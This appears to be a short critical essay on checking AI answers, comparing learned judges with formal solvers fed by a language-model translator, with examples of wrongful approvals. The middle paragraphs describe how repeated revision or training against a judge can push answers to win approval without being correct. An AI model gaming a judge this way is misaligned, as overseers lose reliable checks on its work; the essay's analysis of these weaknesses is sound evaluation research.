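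*Position* (2026) argues that problems with strict constraints need certified correctness, because even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. It proposes that a language model translate the problem and a sound program such as Lean or Z3 make the decision, and maintains that this preserves the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the formulas, not the translation. Amazon's service has this design and still made 10 wrongful approvals. On problems stated in ordinary language, a solver with a fallible translator and a fallible judge both make mistakes, so one has to compare the number and kind of mistakes each makes.

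The revision experiment seems to me a more serious objection than the error rate, because a judge that is right about 92% of its approvals when it sees each answer once may approve almost anything after ten attempts to satisfy it.

Training a model against a judge applies the same pressure on a much larger scale. Amazon's service stayed more reliable under revision, but it also approved more than twice as many answers at the end as at the start. Some of that increase may come from answers that happened to suit its translator.

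Judges also have trouble evaluating work by a stronger model. Information Age reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the papers OpenAI published in October, the model called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. The mathematician can't tell from this verdict whether the judge found a real flaw or failed to follow an argument beyond its ability, and so still needs either the expert audit or a proof in Lean.
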